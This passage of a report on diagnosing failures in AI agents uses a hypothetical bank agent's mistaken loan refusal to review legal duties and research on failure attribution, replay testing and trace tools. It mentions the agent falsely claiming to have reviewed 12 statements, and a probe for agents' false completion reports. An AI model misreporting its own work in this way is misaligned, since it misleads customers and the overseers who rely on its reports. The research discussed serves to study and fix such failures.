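The stated reason for the refusal was that the customer's debt was too high relative to income. This accurately reports what the agent considered, but the debt figure included a loan the customer had repaid five months earlier.

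Under Regulation B, the reason is probably adequate. The regulation's sample notice includes a very similar phrase, "excessive obligations in relation to income", and the agent did refuse because of that ratio. The customer's lawyer could object that the principal reason was the $310 loan, since the agent would have approved the request without it. That describes the cause well, but the objection would probably fail because a lender need not explain how a factor counted against an applicant. The separate notice about the bureau's report would give the customer a way to find the mistake.

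Under the GDPR, the same phrase is probably inadequate for a fully automated refusal. The customer cannot learn from it which debts the bank counted or where the figures came from, and without that information cannot effectively contest the decision. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was also too general for CK to work out how the company had reached the score.

The refusal could still be unlawful even if the bank gave an adequate reason for it. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the bank must be able to demonstrate that it complies. It would struggle to do so here, because its own files contained a statement showing that the loan was no longer outstanding. The false claim about the 12 statements could also breach rules against misleading customers.

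The answer changes once the customer reports the repayment. In December the bank could truthfully say that its agent had refused because of a 45% ratio. If it checks the July statement and then repeats that reason, it can no longer claim to describe the customer's debts accurately, because it knows the correct figure is 35%.

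## What engineers need

Once the bank has corrected the refusal, its engineers need to know which step or component to change so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out. All eight of the bank agent's steps ran without an error message, so the first sign of trouble might be a customer's complaint.

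### Where an error appears and where it begins

The wrong ratio appears at step 7, when the calculator returns 45%. The calculator divided 1,395 by 3,100 correctly, so changing it would not fix the error. The wrong debt figure came from the bureau's seven-month-old record at step 5.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a definition that many later studies use. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones accordingly. If the run now succeeds, the error at step t is decisive. When several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

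t* = the smallest t for which the recorded run fails and the corrected run succeeds

By this definition, the decisive error in the bank's case may be at step 4. The definition covers the agent's actions, not the data that a tool returns, and the call to the bureau was reasonable. If the agent had opened all 12 statements at step 4, it would have seen the repayment. But it might still have trusted the bureau's total, so nobody can be sure without running the agent again.

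| Step | What went wrong | What the bank could change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent skipped nine statements | The instructions, or the tool, so that it opens all 12 |
| 5 | An old record entered the run | The bureau tool, so that it flags records above a set age |
| 7 | The wrong ratio appeared | Nothing, because the arithmetic was right |
| 8 | The refusal went out | The sending tool, so that it holds refusals based on flagged records |

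The bank can't update the bureau's record, so it has to make its correction somewhere other than the source of the bad data.

### How often automated methods find the faulty step

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that answered questions or repaired software, an average of 5.7 per trace. Eight language models then tried to identify both the location and the type of each error. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the question-answering traces and 5% on the coding traces. Length was part of the difficulty, since the coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and were too long for three of the models. Sauron, the grading system that checks each claim against the trace, has since scored 44% and 10%.

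TRAIL covers all kinds of errors, including trivial ones, and 42% of them are formatting errors or ignored instructions. An engineer with a failed run mainly wants to find the error that decided the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, tests this with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion, so the reference answers are themselves judgements about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

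When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It found the exact step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but it was still right only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would score 11.6% on the same average.

Scores have improved a great deal since then. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which earlier results each step used, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* at step 16 and gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

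*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small program to score each step from the internal states of a language model that reads the trace. The next table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step. Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark with 12,326 runs, according to *CatchBench* (2026), and its makers planted the errors.

| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro (text runs) |
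|---|---|---|
| One model reads the whole trace (GLM-5.2) | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| DeFA (GLM-5.2) | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| ReCast | 41.6% | 91.4% |

The two studies used different samples of Who&When Pro, and ReCast was trained on other runs from that benchmark, so its 91.4% may be partly due to learning how the benchmark's errors are planted. The first row is more informative because it compares the same simple method on both kinds of error, and the method did almost four times as well on planted errors as on natural ones. A bank should therefore expect results closer to the Who&When column, where even the best method is wrong nearly half the time.

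DeFA's advantage also depends on how exact the answer has to be. It came within three steps of the correct step in 71.7% of the Who&When runs, compared with 68.5% for the simple method. In a run of 100 steps, an approximate answer from the cheaper method might be enough for an engineer to find the fault, but it would be little use in the bank's run of eight steps.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses help prevent later failures. They gave the diagnoses to a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis. For an engineer, this is better evidence of usefulness than agreement with expert labels.

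### Tracing an error through a causal graph

Some methods search for the cause without calling a language model. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describes one that works in four stages:

1. Build a graph in which each action is a node. Link consecutive actions by the same agent, messages between agents, and actions that produce data to the actions that use it.
2. Start at the action where the error became visible.
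3. Follow the links backwards, first to the actions directly before it, then to those before them, up to a set distance. Every action found this way is a candidate.
4. Give each candidate a score and rank them.

The score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence

Position measures where the action comes in the run, and structure measures how it connects to other actions. Content covers words such as "error" and "maybe", flow covers changes from one agent to another, and confidence covers any confidence the agent stated.

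On 550 artificial failures, AgentTrace ranked the true cause first 94.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, which is now an old model. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per trace, and GPT-4 took 8.3. But Wang had planted 60% of the faults at the second or third step, and position alone found 87.3% of the causes, so the method may have learned where the faults occur in this benchmark. The published formula also doesn't fully explain the result. Two of its four position measures, the distance from the start and the distance from the end, always add up to the same total, so they cannot affect the ranking.

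The method would work poorly on the bank's run. A single agent took all eight steps, so each step is linked to the next, and following the links back from the refusal makes every earlier step a candidate. Only the ranking could then narrow them down. Following only the data links would leave fewer candidates, because those links lead from the refusal to the 45%, the $1,395 and the bureau's record.

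### Replay after changing a step

All these methods estimate what would have happened if a step had been different. Engineers can test this by replaying the run with that step changed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced a benchmark with full traces, reports that full traces make it significantly easier to find the responsible step and that replay helps further.

An engineer first restores the state before the chosen step, including the context and any files or database entries that the agent had changed. The engineer then alters one action or one result, lets the agent continue and records the outcome. Unlike a deletion test, which only removes an input, a replay can also put something correct in its place. The engineer repeats this several times and runs the same number of replays without the alteration.

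Suppose the bank's engineers get these results, which are invented:

| Change | Refusals in ten replays |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Step 4 opens all 12 statements | 6 |
| Step 5 returns a current record without the loan | 0 |
| A new instruction tells the agent to check each loan in the bureau's record against the statements | 0 |

The third row confirms that the old record caused the refusal, but the bank can't make the bureau supply a newer one. The bank can have the agent open all the statements, but in this example the agent often relies on the bureau's record anyway. The new instruction works in all ten replays, so it is the best candidate for a repair. The engineers should still test it on customers who do owe the money, because an instruction that made the agent approve everyone would also score zero here.

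Because models choose their actions partly at random, a single changed outcome is weak evidence that the engineers' change caused it. Suppose the engineers run three replays with a change and three without, and only the three unchanged ones end in refusal. If the change had no effect, the refusals would still divide this way one time in 20. The difference in the table between ten refusals and six could also be due to chance. If opening the statements made no difference, all four approvals would fall in the changed group about 4% of the time, so more replays would be worthwhile.

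A replay that still fails does not prove the changed step was harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the later steps are adjusted to be correct, but a real agent can make a new mistake after the first one is fixed.

Outside data may also have changed since the original run, so engineers need the stored results from that run, plus archived copies of anything the agent might open for the first time in a rerun.

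Irreversible actions are the most serious obstacle to replay. Step 8 sends a message, so ten replays without safeguards could send the customer ten more decision messages. The engineers have to replace the sending tool with a stand-in that records the message and returns a normal confirmation. The bureau lookup may need a stand-in too, since some credit checks are recorded on the customer's file.

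### Asking a simulator what would have happened

A simulator avoids these side effects and can produce situations that no log contains. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that uses a driving simulator to explain vehicles' behaviour. A user asks a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?", and a language model sends queries to the simulator. These can add or remove a vehicle, change what a vehicle does at a given time, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The model writes an explanation after each result and can continue for up to ten rounds.

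In one scenario, vehicle 1 merged into vehicle 0's lane. When the simulator prevented the merge, vehicle 0 stayed where it was. This test gave the model evidence that vehicle 1 was the cause, so it did not have to rely on what usually happens in traffic.

The researchers tested AXIS in ten scenarios with five language models, and compared its explanations with those the same models gave without a simulator. With AXIS, correctness ratings rose for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Its explanations also helped an evaluator predict the vehicle's goal with four of the models. Predictions of the vehicle's next action improved with two models and got worse with three.

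These gains are probably overstated. The evaluator was another language model, Claude 3.5, and no people took part. Gyevnár and colleagues also scored AXIS on its best-rated round, while the comparison models had only one attempt. The vehicles used conventional planning algorithms, so the study did not test explanations of agents built on language models.

The idea would still suit the bank. Its engineers could build a test version of the bureau that returns records of any age, and find out how old a record must be before the agent starts to check the statements. But a simulator can reveal only the problems its designers make possible, so a test bureau that always returned current records would never have led to the mistaken refusal.

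### Tools for reading traces

Engineers still have to understand a trace before they can choose a step to change. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who regularly use coding agents, eight of them software engineers. The participants distrusted summaries written by the agent and preferred evidence of what it had done. In existing logs, they could see a failed command but not the chain of events behind it. They also disliked having to choose between letting a mistaken agent continue and restarting it, which would throw away good work.

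The researchers then built VibeTrace, which draws a run as a branching diagram. Each action is a node whose size shows how long it took, and failed actions are red. A user can click on an earlier node and give new instructions to start a new branch from there, while the old branch remains visible for comparison. In one example, a user disliked the visual style an agent had chosen for a website. The user went back to just before the agent began building, kept the agreed list of features and told the agent to ask about the design first.

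In a controlled comparison, 20 people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each person saw five runs in VibeTrace and five in the native log of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace is built on.

| | VibeTrace | Native log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
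| Average time per question | 44.0 seconds | 99.7 seconds |

The differences are large, and variation in skill does not explain them, because each person used both displays. But VibeTrace's makers wrote the questions, and choosing from a list of possible causes is easier than finding one unaided. The study also did not test whether people could repair the agent. The red nodes would not help with the bank's refusal, because every action succeeded. To make the diagram useful here, the bank would have to add its own warnings, such as a mark on any record more than six months old.

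*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, concentrates on the data that passes between steps. It starts from an ordinary log and creates a node for each tool call and for each input and output. If a later call contains a file name, web address or identifier from an earlier result, the program links the two. It also records weaker clues, such as a shared value, as possible links. A language model can then suggest changes to the graph, but the program rejects any that refer to missing items or reverse the order of events. The graph keeps exact links, possible links and the model's changes distinct, so an engineer can see how much to trust each one.

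To compare runs, AgentTrails describes each tool call by its tool, its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and its original sources. It then computes a weighted similarity between calls:

similarity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Each s compares one feature on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The program merges similar calls from different runs into a single node and counts how many runs support it. An engineer can then see the path that most runs share and where individual runs leave it. In one example from genetics, the best of three runs went directly from the data to the analysis, while the other two made extra calls that led away from it.

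Evidence for AgentTrails is still thin. The researchers present two worked examples but no user study. They have labelled the correct links in ten traces and call the first results promising, but give no figures.

### When many runs explain more than one

Comparing many runs is most useful when the agent's behaviour varies. The bank's engineers cannot tell from a single trace whether the agent usually skips statements or did so only once. They also cannot tell which of several faults causes the most mistakes and deserves attention first.

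Errors in diagnosis also matter less when engineers look at many failures together. Zhang and colleagues studied the failures of one system with four main agents. Their three methods seldom found the exact step, but all three identified the same agent as the experts did as the cause of the most failures. Results from one such system are modest evidence, but they suggest that a method too unreliable to explain one customer's refusal could still help engineers decide which component to work on.

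Suppose the bank checks 300 refusals against its customers' statements, with these invented results:

| Age of the bureau's record | Refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Up to six months | 240 | 6 (2.5%) |
| More than six months | 60 | 12 (20%) |

The pattern is much stronger evidence than a single case that old records are the cause. But it is still a correlation, and customers with old records might differ in other ways, so the engineers should use the comparison to identify a likely cause, then test it with replay.

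Comparing runs cannot reveal the effect of something that never varies. If the agent opens exactly three of the 12 statements in every run, engineers have no run with all 12 open for comparison, and opening only three will look harmless. They can learn more by replaying a single run with all 12 open. One run is also enough when the fault lies in ordinary code that behaves the same way every time.

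*TraceSIR* (2026) uses language models to write reports that combine findings from several traces, but its method assumes a moderate number of them. A bank with 500 requests a day would have to select runs first, for example every refusal that a customer disputed and a random sample of the rest.

### Whether debugging needs the model's internals

Some engineers might object that traces show only what an agent did. The trace contains no reliable reason why the agent opened three statements, and that choice came from computations inside the model. On this view, an engineer who changes the instructions without understanding those computations is trying to correct the agent's behavior without addressing its cause.

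Recent work has found useful information inside models, but mostly in a different model from the one that failed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the faulty step from the internal states of small models reading traces from Who&When. The table compares the probes for one of these models, Qwen 7B, with models' direct answers.

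| Method | Exact step, short traces | Exact step, long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, best of three ways of asking | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B, probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Best large proprietary model, asked directly | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The small model evidently held information that it did not use in its answers. Zheng and colleagues also improved its answers by strengthening the connection between the parts that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the output. But the probes learned from labelled examples, and the percentages imply that there were only 63 short traces and 28 long ones. A larger model that only read the text did better on both.

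Jin and colleagues also used the internal states of a model that reads the trace, and DeFA found more of the faulty steps in Who&When from the text alone. These studies are therefore about building better trace readers, and they do not show that an engineer needs the internal states of the agent that made the mistake.

Xu and colleagues' probe for false completion reports supports the objection better, because it used the agent's internal states and outperformed judges that read the record. However, it did not identify a step or component to change.

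The objection makes little practical difference to the bank. Its vendor probably doesn't give it access to the model's internal states, and even with access, its engineers could not change the model. They can change the instructions, tools and checks around the model, and use replay to test whether a change works without knowing why the model stopped at three statements. The vendor, however, would have good reason to look inside the model if the agent kept skipping files under many different instructions and in many customers' systems, because the model itself would then need changing.
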